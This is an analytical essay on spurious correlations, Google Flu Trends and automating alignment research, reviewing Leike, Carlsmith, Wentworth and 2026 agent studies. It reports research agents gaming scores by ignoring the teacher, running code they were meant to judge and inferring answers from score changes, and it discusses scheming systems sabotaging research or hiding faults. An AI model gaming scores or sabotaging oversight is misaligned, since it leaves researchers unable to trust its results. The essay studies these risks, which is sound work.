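The usual test of statistical significance has a threshold of 5 per cent, so an unrelated pair passes one time in twenty. The team can therefore expect about 25,000 correlations that are "significant" but meaningless. An AI agent that compared 1,000 readings from inside a model with a record of when the model lied would find about 50 that passed by chance.

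More cases do not reduce these numbers, because one in twenty unrelated pairs still passes the test. The correlation needed to pass falls from about 0.2 with 100 cases (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) to about 0.02 with 10,000. The false findings therefore become weaker, and a team that looks at their size will be less impressed by them.

Statisticians have good remedies for this. If the team sets the threshold at one in ten million instead of one in twenty, it can expect only 0.05 false findings among all the pairs, though it will also miss some weak relationships that are real. Or it can use a held-out test, setting some of the data aside and checking its findings on them afterwards. About 1,250 of the 25,000 false correlations would pass this second test, and about 60 would pass a third. Neither remedy needs a theory of what the team measured, so the calculation is a weak argument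 against data-driven science, though it is a strong one against careless searching.

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, try to make the argument independent of any particular test. They use Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics about patterns that must appear in anything large enough. In the string 01100110, for example, neither digit occurs at three evenly spaced positions. Adding a 0 at the end puts zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, while adding a 1 puts ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 strings of nine binary digits contain such a pattern, even those produced by tossing a coin. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to patterns of any length and any number of different symbols, if the string is long enough.

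A second theorem does the same for relations between things. Among any six people, there are always three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. More generally, suppose someone sorts all the pairs of items in a collection, or all the groups of some larger size, into a fixed number of kinds by any rule. If the collection is large enough, it will contain a set of items, as large as one likes, whose pairs or groups are all of the same kind.

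Calude and Longo define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They argue that most correlations are spurious because most possible databases are random, meaning that no program can describe them in much less space than a full listing takes. For a string of 2,048 binary digits, the chance that any program could shorten it by 13.6 per cent is less than 1 in 10⁸².

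The theorems show that a pattern's mere existence in a large data set is not evidence of anything, however much data is collected, but they don't show that a correlation in real data is probably spurious. Calude and Longo treat all possible strings as equally likely, and real records are not typical of such strings. People routinely compress text files, for example, which would be practically impossible if the files were random in this sense. The patterns that must appear are also very small compared with the data. A binary string needs 35 digits to guarantee four equal, evenly spaced digits, and 1,132 to guarantee six. An analyst would not consider six matching entries among 1,132 significant, and the theorem does not guarantee a correlation across the whole table.

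Their argument about prediction is more troublesome for Anderson. Predicting from past data alone requires a past situation similar to the present one, and in a system with many parts, such situations may practically never recur. For example, if 100 balls start in one urn and every second a randomly chosen ball is moved to the other urn, all the balls will eventually return to the first urn, but on average this takes about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, some three trillion times the age of the universe. Forecasters avoid the problem by assuming that only a few features of a situation matter, and they need either theory or a great deal of varied data to identify those features.

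Calude and Longo think that searching large databases can enrich the scientific method but cannot replace it, and they say they are not criticising data science itself. Their position is reasonable, but their theorems support it less than the title of their paper suggests.

### Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure of data-driven prediction is a model that performed well on held-out data. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish a weekly figure for the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's engineers tried to estimate it sooner from web searches. They tested each of the 50 million most common US search queries separately, in nine regions, to see how closely its frequency followed the CDC's figure. This required no knowledge of influenza. They combined the best 45 queries into a model and fitted it to 1,152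 weekly figures from 2003 to 2007. On 42 later, held-out weeks in each region, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008. The next year it missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic, as *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* recounts. Google responded by raising the number of queries to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates reached more than double the CDC's figure and peaked three weeks late. Google closed the service in 2015, after two more revisions.

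David Lazer and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), find two main causes of Google Flu Trends' errors. Google had searched 50 million queries for matches to only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match by chance. Searches about high school basketball were among the 100 best matches because the basketball and flu seasons coincide. The engineers left out such queries, but the model still partly detected winter rather than flu, so it missed the first wave of swine flu, which came in spring.

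The other cause was that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest related searches, and in early 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could increase searches about flu even when no more people were ill. Lazer and colleagues think these changes explain the long run of overestimates better than the usual explanation, that news reports had alarmed people.

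The held-out test could not have revealed either fault, because the 42 weeks included one ordinary winter and no pandemic, and Google had not yet made the changes. Correlation was also a poor measure of success. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues point out in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022) that estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15. A held-out test protects against chance patterns, but only while the process that produces the data stays the same. An alignment team has the same difficulty if it trains a lie detector on one AI model and uses it on the next, because the new model's training may alter the signals the detector relies on.

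Katsikopoulos and colleagues also compared Google's estimates with a simple rule, which predicts that this week's figure will equal the last one the CDC published. From 2007 to 2015, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google by 0.38. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, had already objected to such comparisons because the CDC's first figures are incomplete and the final ones aren't available until later. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used the first figures where they could get them, the rule still did better, with an average error of 0.27 points compared with Google's 0.42.

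But Kandula and Shaman also found that the searches contained useful information. They trained a program to correct Google's estimates using the CDC's and Google's figures for the preceding weeks. This reduced the squared error by 44 per cent overall and by 80 per cent in 2012–13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures. The model described in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, which also uses Google searches, did better than every version of Google Flu Trends. Lazer and colleagues themselves say in *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, that the problems are not inherent in big data research.

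Neither of these improvements came from a theory of influenza, although critics often cite Google Flu Trends as proof that data need theory. The simple rule uses one number, and Kandula and Shaman's program learned its correction from data. Both did well because they used new CDC figures every week. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, doubts that simplicity is what makes a forecast accurate and suggests adaptability as the alternative. Google's engineers most needed to know how their own search engine affected what people typed.

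### Whether a machine can learn the framing

Andrews, Leonelli and Frické show that researchers use theory to frame their questions, but this does not refute Pietsch, who already accepts it. Whether a machine could also learn the framing remains in dispute.

One of Andrews's own sources suggests that it could. The philosopher John Norton argues that inductions are always justified by particular facts about the subject, which scientists have established by earlier research, and never by a universal rule. If he is right, the background assumptions for one inference are the conclusions of previous ones. A machine could then use what it found in one round to choose its variables and categories in the next. For example, it could try a thousand ways of grouping hospital records and keep whichever predicted fever best.

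The machine needs a target to rank the groupings, though, and choosing that target is part of the framing. Google's engineers treated the CDC's figure as the true measure of flu. Kandula and Shaman note that this figure counts only people who are ill enough to see a doctor, whereas nobody knows how ill people have to be before they search the web. If Google had rewarded a program for matching the CDC's figure, the reward would not have depended on whether doctors' visits were the right target.

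A person would ask because they know something about doctors, patients and mild illness. An AI system trained on medical literature might know the same things and raise the same question. It would be using theory, as Andrews says it must, but it would have learned it from text. The arguments that data need theory do not rule this out, because they show that every inference needs assumptions, not that a human has to supply them.

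## Three views on automating alignment research

The philosophers leave open how much of a research project a machine could take over. Alignment researchers have to decide this in practice, because AI agents already do part of their work. Researchers broadly agree that agents can write code and run experiments, but disagree about what else to hand over, in what order, and how anyone would notice a mistake. Much of the disagreement goes back to a plan from 2022.

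### Leike's plan

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that researchers build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems, instead of trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. He argued that people can solve only a tiny part of all problems, and that a permanent solution to alignment may be outside that part. He called such a system a minimal viable product, the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

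Such a system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. It would not need to be fully aligned either, because it could do useful research without access to the open internet, and even if it withheld some of what it knew, as long as it sometimes told people something helpful. Leike's team had more promising ideas than people to pursue them. With automation, a company could get more alignment research done by buying more computing power.

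The plan depends on people recognising good research that they could not have produced. Leike found it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to think of one. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. He also argued that if people cannot recognise a good proposal from an AI system, even with AI help, they will not recognise one from a human colleague, so the field would be stuck in any case.

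Judging ideas can be much easier than inventing them and still not be accurate enough. Leike asked what the best of a million ideas from a future language model would look like. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and reviewers accept every good idea but also one bad idea in 100. From a million ideas they would accept 1,000 good ones and 9,990 bad ones, so only about one accepted idea in eleven would be good. Generating more ideas wouldn't change that proportion, but accepting only one bad idea in 10,000 would raise it to about ten in eleven.

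Leike also acknowledged the risk that a system able to do the daily work of alignment experiments might speed up AI development even more than it sped up alignment, because most of that work resembles ordinary machine learning research. He thought companies would probably automate machine learning research anyway.

### Automating whatever people can score

Four years later, Leike helped to test a version of the plan. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., 2026) proposes automating tasks that are "outcome-gradable", meaning that a score chosen in advance shows whether the work succeeded. The main reason given is that researchers' time is scarce, and working on well-specified problems leaves them less of it for the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement.

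The researchers chose the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. The score runs from 0, if the strong model does no better than its teacher, to 1, if it does as well as it would have with correct answers to learn from. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, whereas two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven.

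A common objection is that AI agents lack research taste, the experienced scientist's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste means picking directions that turn out to work, a team may do as well by trying many different ones. An elegant method, such as estimating the probability that each of the weak teacher's answers is correct, may do worse than training a model on its own answers. They also compared two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent started from a different, loosely described direction. In the other, the agents chose their own directions and soon settled on a few approaches. The first team improved faster and finished with a higher score.

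Diversity looks less important in a later study. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set similar agents to reduce ten faults in language models, including deception and flattery. How widely the agents explored did not correlate with how well they scored, and starting five agents from five different human ideas did not help. The agents began with a survey of published methods and mostly settled on the leading one. For flattery, 98 per cent of their attempts used the same basic technique. Diversity may matter more when the known methods work badly, as they did on the problem of the weak teacher, but two studies are too few to tell.

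Both studies nevertheless support the same division of labour. In Chen and colleagues' version, people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods on a scale people cannot match, and people then refine the best ones. An agent cost them about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for an experienced researcher.

If agents can raise almost any score, the hard part is finding scores worth raising, so Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of how people direct research agents, supports this. It found that people still play a pivotal part when agents create benchmarks, particularly in coming up with the idea.

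Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classifies the design of measures as conceptual research, although alignment researchers usually do it alongside their experiments. He expects the rest of experimental work to become automated without special effort, because it takes much the same skills as making AI more capable, so he would put the effort into better measures. He adds that relying on scores could backfire if developers are better at devising training that produces well-behaved systems than at measuring whether it has done so. Choosing the training that scores best could then give them a worse system than following their own judgement.

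Chen and colleagues accept a similar limit. Some faults have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring. Without a benchmark, the agents have nothing to work towards.

Pietsch's account of data-driven science fits this division of labour well. People supply the external theory by choosing the fault, the measure and the models, and the machine searches. It seems to search better with less guidance. In preliminary runs, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow or work from specific ideas that a model had listed beforehand.

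But the agents worked more like Semmelweis than like a classification tree sorting hospital records. When an agent planned its own work, it often ran a small experiment to test the hypothesis behind an idea before starting a full training run. If a run failed, the agent could read the logs, find the cause and try again, whereas a search guided only by scores might abandon the idea. The agents had also learned a great deal of machine learning theory from their training texts. Their success is therefore good evidence that people need not supply the theory themselves once somebody has chosen the score, but it does little to show that research can do without theory.

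The score is also used differently. A program that predicts fever from hospital records has no effect on who falls ill, whereas an agent keeps changing its methods until the score rises, and may raise it without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues' agents found several such shortcuts, none of which the researchers had predicted.

For now, people can understand and check the agents' ideas much faster than they could come up with them. Wen and colleagues expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. Science would then consist of raising scores without understanding why they rise, much as Pietsch expects when machines take over more of the process. Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

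### Automating the experiments first

Carlsmith adopts Leike's idea but sets a higher standard. He defines an "alignment MVP" as an AI system that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He thinks building one is urgent because companies may soon use AI to develop more capable AI very quickly. If safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few, they may not have enough time.

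He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. On one route people do all the research, and on the other they build an alignment MVP first. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, so the MVP can't be harder to build. Anyone who could succeed by the first route could therefore succeed by the second, and the second might work where the first fails. This is a good reason to aim for an alignment MVP, but people may still wrongly believe they have built one.

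The research could go ahead at full speed while people checked it and stepped in when they found a problem, so they would not have to hand over all responsibility to such a system.

#### Judging the work and judging its source

People can decide whether to trust a piece of research by examining the research itself or the process that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook, which a reader could judge by working through the physics or by looking into the authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems incapable of inventing such a story. The same alibi would be very weak evidence if Bob were a superintelligence, because he could have invented it.

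This distinction weakens Leike's answer to doubters, which was that people who cannot judge an AI system's proposals could not judge a colleague's either. People usually have good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. The same paper may therefore need closer checking if an AI system wrote it.

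AI systems could help people examine the work, an approach called scalable oversight. Its methods include breaking a difficult judgement into smaller ones and having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Carlsmith does not know how far these methods can go. A huge team of ordinary online workers probably still could not assess new research in string theory, however many debates they listened to.

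Researchers can also study how an AI system's behaviour carries over from tasks that people can grade to tasks that they cannot. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not at level three. Researchers can train a system on level one, test it on level two, and treat the result as evidence of how it would do on level three. Or they can look inside the system for signs of what it is trying to do.

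#### How experiments could help with conceptual research

Carlsmith would automate experimental research first because people are fairly good at checking it. The agents could then do an enormous amount of it, and much of that work could go into testing the methods that people need for judging conceptual research. He suggests several experiments:

- Have one AI system argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and see whether a judge who knows nothing about the subject ends up with the truth.
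- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI help enables those people to spot them.
- Train a model only on data up to a certain date and ask it to forecast what happened next.

Carlsmith argues that it is not circular to build an AI system that can do conceptual research before doing that research oneself, because people need not do much physics to build one that can do physics. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP will mostly require the kind of experimental work that researchers already do. He assumes that a safe superintelligence will also require new ideas that nobody can test at the time.

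Carlsmith's approach resembles Norton's view of induction, in which the results of one investigation become the background assumptions of the next. The experiments would establish which methods of judging research are reliable, and people would then use those methods where they could not check the answer directly. But Norton's background facts concern the subject under study, while Carlsmith would apply facts about string theory or past events to AI safety. He therefore has to assume that a method that works in one field will work in the other.

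Carlsmith also departs from Popper, who held that the source of an idea has no bearing on whether it is right. Carlsmith could agree about research that people can test, but when they have no adequate test, knowing how an AI system reached its conclusion becomes part of the evidence for it.

#### Whether experiments are enough

Some people think experiments can never show how to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith answers seven of their arguments in an appendix. The simplest is that nobody can safely run the most important test, which is to give a superintelligence a real chance to seize power and see what it does. He agrees, but says that evidence often supports predictions about untried cases. For example, before we hand Bob a butcher's knife, we can be confident that he won't stab us with it.

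This example is less reassuring than it sounds. We trust Bob partly because we know how people in general behave when they hold knives, and we have no such experience with superintelligences. Carlsmith says critics have to explain why a real chance of taking power should make a difference. They can plausibly answer that a scheming system would behave well until it had such a chance. In reply to another objection, he accepts that AI systems might subvert tests in this way and that the problem is crucial, but he thinks experiments can help a great deal with it.

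Another objection is that more capable systems bring new problems, so studying weaker ones is not enough. Carlsmith replies that researchers could study the superintelligence itself, unless it could take over as soon as it existed. He expects it would be much easier to contain if researchers only examined its internal workings and gave it no tasks.

Critics also say that finding a fault does not fix it, and that developers who keep adjusting a system until a test no longer finds the fault have probably just hidden it. Carlsmith thinks this depends on how they use the test, because training a system directly to pass it creates much more pressure towards hiding the fault than using it only to check the finished system. He is right to separate the two, though developers who throw out every system that fails the check are still selecting for systems that pass it.

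Others argue that aligning a superintelligence will take very deep understanding, like a rocket engineer's understanding of rockets, and that experiments cannot provide it. Carlsmith asks how much of the theory behind rockets or nuclear reactors was impossible to test. This is a good answer to the claim that deep understanding can only come from untestable philosophy. However, rocket engineers could learn from rockets that blew up on the test stand, and people may not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. Carlsmith also doubts that people must make much progress in ethics themselves before they can build AI systems as good at it as humans.

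The plan becomes more dangerous if the systems doing the research are scheming. They could sabotage their work, hold back good ideas or distort the evidence about their own behaviour. People would have to rely on checking the research itself, which is easier for experiments than for conceptual work. Carlsmith finds the prospect of using scheming systems for this research frightening, and would accept it only as a temporary measure, to produce enough research to rule out scheming in later systems.

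### Keeping the deciding judgements with people

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people who hand alignment research to AI will be in the position of the client in the comedy sketch "The Expert". The client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink, and concludes that this is possible "in principle" even after the expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them.

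The client does not know what to ask for and may misunderstand the answer. She may also hire someone as ignorant as she is, because it takes some expertise to recognise an expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who says that American car companies cannot get beautiful cars by hiring great designers, because people with bad taste cannot tell which designers are great. Developers who train an AI system by rewarding good alignment research have the same problem if they cannot tell which research is good.

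Wentworth gives a deliberately crude example, though he expects real mistakes to be subtler. Somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed, and the model produces the kind of text that would follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer had nothing to do with whether the plan would work. The example is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge AI research by its source, because the inspection was accurate and the boss still drew the wrong conclusion from it.

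Wentworth thinks the worst part is that the client does not realise anything has gone wrong, so she cannot improve by trial and error. A better user interface would prevent some mistakes, but its designer would have to know which mistakes to prevent. He therefore advises people who hope to automate alignment research to become more expert in alignment themselves, particularly in the problems of systems much smarter than people. He thinks even partial expertise would help.

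A reviewer of the essay objected that it overlooks the main reason for hope, which is that people can understand an idea more easily than they can invent it. Otherwise, someone who had solved alignment would be no more able to convince people than someone who had not. This is a fair reply to the claim that outsourcing cannot work at all, but it does not show that people judge alignment research accurately enough, because the reviewers in the calculation about a million ideas recognised every good idea and still accepted mostly bad ones.

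*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* describes a related worry but expresses doubt about it. If people do not know how to do the research, an AI system that learns from them may repeat their errors. People would only have to grade the work, not produce it, but this may not help much. For example, in 2021, many people could not tell whether Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two prominent alignment researchers, was right about how suddenly AI would advance.

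#### Precise questions and good directions

Africa thinks formalisation and strategic judgement have replaced technical execution as the main bottleneck. He predicts how soon AI will automate a task from how easily people can check the result, how clearly they can specify the task, how quickly they get feedback, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. Carrying out a specified experiment scores well on all five. In March 2026 he expected AI to take over nearly all such work in alignment within six to twelve months.

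Africa thinks AI helps much less with formalisation. One of his examples is defining deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims. The definition has to be precise enough for someone to write a test and be confident that it measures the right thing. An AI system can suggest twenty definitions, but a person still has to decide which one captures the original worry. Africa expected AI to make this work perhaps twice as productive, with no larger change in the 18 months to September 2027. He suspects that deciding which research matters will be the last part to be automated. In the meantime, he says, good research direction becomes more valuable as experiments get cheaper, so funders should stop paying mainly for people to run them.

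His evidence is mostly informal. Researchers on three of his team's five research programmes said they had not yet found the right precise questions. He describes the quantitative evidence on formalisation as thin and asks readers to tell him about any good benchmarks. He bases his forecast about strategic judgement partly on the fact that researchers who expected AI to automate experiments had not claimed the same for strategy.

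Africa also describes two things that could prove him wrong. The first is better ways to check claims about alignment, which would turn much of formalisation into ordinary technical work. The second is that research taste might turn out to be a kind of search that people do quickly and without noticing. Wen and colleagues suggest something similar when they ask whether agents need taste or only diversity.

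#### Honest agents and a wrong assessment

Africa is mostly concerned about what AI can do. Bowkis and colleagues argue that handing alignment research over to AI agents could be disastrous even if the agents are capable and honest. They imagine a programme in which each generation of agents works with people to align the next and produce an overall safety assessment. If the assessment is good enough, the company releases the new agents, which join the workforce and help assess their successors.

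Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that this programme could fail even if nobody cheats and the research looks convincing, because the assessment is wrong and the company releases a dangerous system. They set aside two other possibilities, that scheming agents sabotage the programme and that the researchers can't find a way to align the next generation but at least know they have failed.

They expect this because alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and reviewers' judgement on these tasks is systematically flawed. An agent that learns from these reviewers will make the errors those reviewers tend to miss. They also expect errors to be harder to spot in research done by AI than in research done by humans, and point out that many correct results can mislead people who overlook what the results have in common.

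At first the agents would run experiments, and people would make most of the important judgements, such as setting the targets and deciding what the results implied about a released system. Later the agents would invent new measures and write more and more of the safety assessments, in terms that people might find unfamiliar. People would then be more like a funding body reading reports from the researchers it pays. The more the automation succeeded, the more the outcome would depend on judgements that people could not check.

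Later experiments corrected the physicists who believed in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers cannot count on this, because a company may act on an overoptimistic assessment before anyone finds the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes the difficulty more generally as a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is.

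Bowkis and colleagues consider the same remedies as Carlsmith and think that both have unsolved problems. People could train an agent on tasks they can grade and hope that it also does well on tasks they can't, but they would need some way to grade the harder tasks to confirm this. For example, researchers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would learn to design better ones. If the existing tests miss some kind of dishonesty, the agent may miss it too. Scalable oversight would split a hard judgement into smaller ones, but experts would still disagree on some of them, and somebody would have to combine them correctly.

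They don't conclude that people should give up. Some of the experiments they propose are very similar to Carlsmith's, such as giving non-experts AI help with tasks that only an expert could otherwise judge. They disagree with him about how much confidence such experiments could justify. He treats the experiments as the way to make progress, but they doubt that success on a stand-in task would be conclusive.

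#### The likeness to the case for theory

Africa's formalisation is the kind of work that Hempel and Andrews say every search needs. Bowkis and colleagues also come close to Hempel's criterion of relevance, because they think a score on an honesty test is evidence about scheming only if a further judgement connects the two.

But Africa's claim that AI cannot yet do this work well enough is a forecast that could prove wrong. Even if it did, Bowkis and colleagues' concern would remain, because people might be unable to tell whether an AI system had devised excellent concepts or subtly bad ones. This problem is separate from the one Andrews and Pietsch argue about, which is what a machine needs in order to find the truth.

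People discovered the faults in Google Flu Trends because the CDC kept publishing its own flu figures. Nobody publishes comparable figures on how many AI systems are scheming, so similar faults in automated alignment research would be harder to discover.

### Where the views part

The three views differ least on experiments. Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers have better access to their subject than neuroscientists do, because they can inspect and alter a model's internal workings and run tests at computer speed. It is uncertain how far this advantage extends. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training. Some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and agents would learn about those much more slowly.

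Choosing a problem can mean choosing a method for reducing a known fault or choosing which faults deserve attention. Agents may already choose methods without human guidance, but success at this is weak evidence that they can choose which faults to work on. Africa is mainly concerned with the choice of faults and research directions, and Wen and colleagues with the choice of methods, so they contradict each other less than they seem to.

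Even the enthusiasts for scoring leave the main work on concepts and measures to people. Bowkis and colleagues add that if agents define the measures as well as improve scores on them, a flaw in one measure will spread to all the research that uses it. Cotton-Barratt nevertheless thinks it is probably worth trying to speed up the automation of conceptual research, despite the risks. He says that if AI could do this research well, the alignment problem would be more or less solved, because the same systems could work out how to automate everything else safely.

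The sharpest disagreement is about checking results and combining them into a judgement about safety. Africa reports that Carlsmith thinks people could verify the case for a system's safety fairly well if it rested on several independent lines of evidence. Strategic judgement would then matter much less, and researchers could concentrate on gathering the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the lines of evidence would be independent, since the same agents, with the same training and assumptions, might have produced them all.

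## Whether AI can design and run the experiments

AI companies use agents to write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge the results. Five studies published between April and October 2026 measured how well agents do this work. Two, both from Anthropic, gave the agents an alignment problem and a fixed score. The other three tested whether agents choose experiments well, invent new methods, and answer open questions.

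### A weak teacher and a strong student

Wen and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The researchers used two small language models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. For each pair of chatbot replies, the teacher guessed which one people had preferred, and the student learned from these guesses, some of which were wrong.

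A student that merely copied its teacher would copy the mistakes too. Researchers hope that the student already has some ability to tell good replies from bad, and that even a poor teacher can bring it out. They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (S − T) ÷ (C − T)

Here T is the teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and C is the accuracy the student would reach if it learned from correct answers. Suppose T is 60 per cent and C is 80 per cent. A student that reaches 64.6 per cent scores 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4 per cent scores 0.97. A student less accurate than its teacher gets a negative score. Researchers need the correct answers to calculate the score, and they would not have them when supervising a system that knew more than they did.

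Two of the researchers had tuned four published methods by hand, and the best scored 0.23. A team of nine AI agents scored 0.97. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace. The agents could read one another's findings on a shared forum, copy one another's code, and send predictions to a server that returned a score without revealing the correct answers. Their work took a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

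The comparison is uneven. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days, they spent about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' 800. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The figure of 0.23 shows how well existing methods worked, but not what people could have achieved with the same time and freedom as the agents.

Most of the agents' methods are fairly easy to understand. One, which scored 0.75, uses the student's internal representation of each training example, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together. If the teacher gave an example's neighbours the same label, that label is more likely to be right. The method ranks the examples by this and three other signals, discards the lower half and trains the student on the rest. Statisticians have long trusted a label more when similar cases share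 it, though Wen and colleagues call the idea alien.

The methods grew more complex early in the search, but later the scores kept rising while complexity hardly changed. The agents often tested which parts of a method mattered and removed the rest.

#### How much guidance the agents needed

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of agents, and the team whose agents started from different suggestions did better. The suggestions were deliberately vague, such as using tools for inspecting a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight than others. According to Anthropic, the team without suggestions still scored almost three times the researchers' score of 0.23. Since there was only one team of each kind, luck may explain part of the difference between the two teams.

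A fixed workflow was harmful because it made the agents start full training even when an idea depended on an unchecked hypothesis. Wen and colleagues saw this pattern in many small runs but did not confirm it at full scale.

#### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks, in which a model judges whether mathematics or code is correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the score of the best human-tuned method. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse, because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

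Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, trains the student on those estimates, and uses the student's answers to improve them. The result rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect this was because they asked the model for its preferences in a very crude way. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but it had scored only 0.78 on the original task. Nobody has reported how the 0.97 method does on a production model.

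Agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge to get the answer. Some trained a model from many random starting points and kept the result that scored best by chance, or worked out correct answers from changes in the score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

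The researchers disqualified the entries that cheated. They had kept mathematics and code out of the main search because agents found so many shortcuts in them. The best method is still probably genuine, because a trick that worked only on chat replies probably would not have scored 0.94 on mathematics.

### Ten known faults

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave newer agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, a task closer to what developers do every day, which was to reduce known faults in existing models by training them further. Besides deception and flattery, the ten faults included obeying instructions hidden in a document, revealing private information, and answering confidently when unsure. For each fault the researchers chose three to five benchmarks, and they measured progress on each one as

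share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before).

This formula resembles the performance gap recovered, with a perfect score in place of C. The researchers combined the shares by taking their geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by working only on the easy benchmarks.

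Before each search, four agents surveyed the published methods. Five others then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, a monitoring model compared the paper with the code, and the agent trained a small model. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents never saw the test questions, and because they submitted a model instead of a list of answers, they could not work out the correct answers from the score, as some had in April. They were also not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

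Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an automated auditing tool, and found that the trained models behaved better for almost every fault and conversation length.

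#### What the benchmarks contributed

Much of this success depended on the researchers' choice of benchmarks. In a separate trial, agents tried to stop a model from obeying hidden instructions, with only one benchmark to guide them. Their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2 per cent and minus 12 per cent, meaning that the model got worse on the second. Three larger trials on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, gave similar results. The agents reduced the fault more generally only when they had a varied set of benchmarks to guide them.

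Even with several benchmarks, the later part of the search may have added little. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for reducing deception, spanning the ranking from bottom to top. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the bottom method scored 8.1, a middle one 5.4 and the top one 5.7, and the last two scores are well within the margin of error of each other. Of the four methods audited for hidden instructions, a middle one scored 2.5 and the top one 2.1. Four methods per fault are too few to show whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

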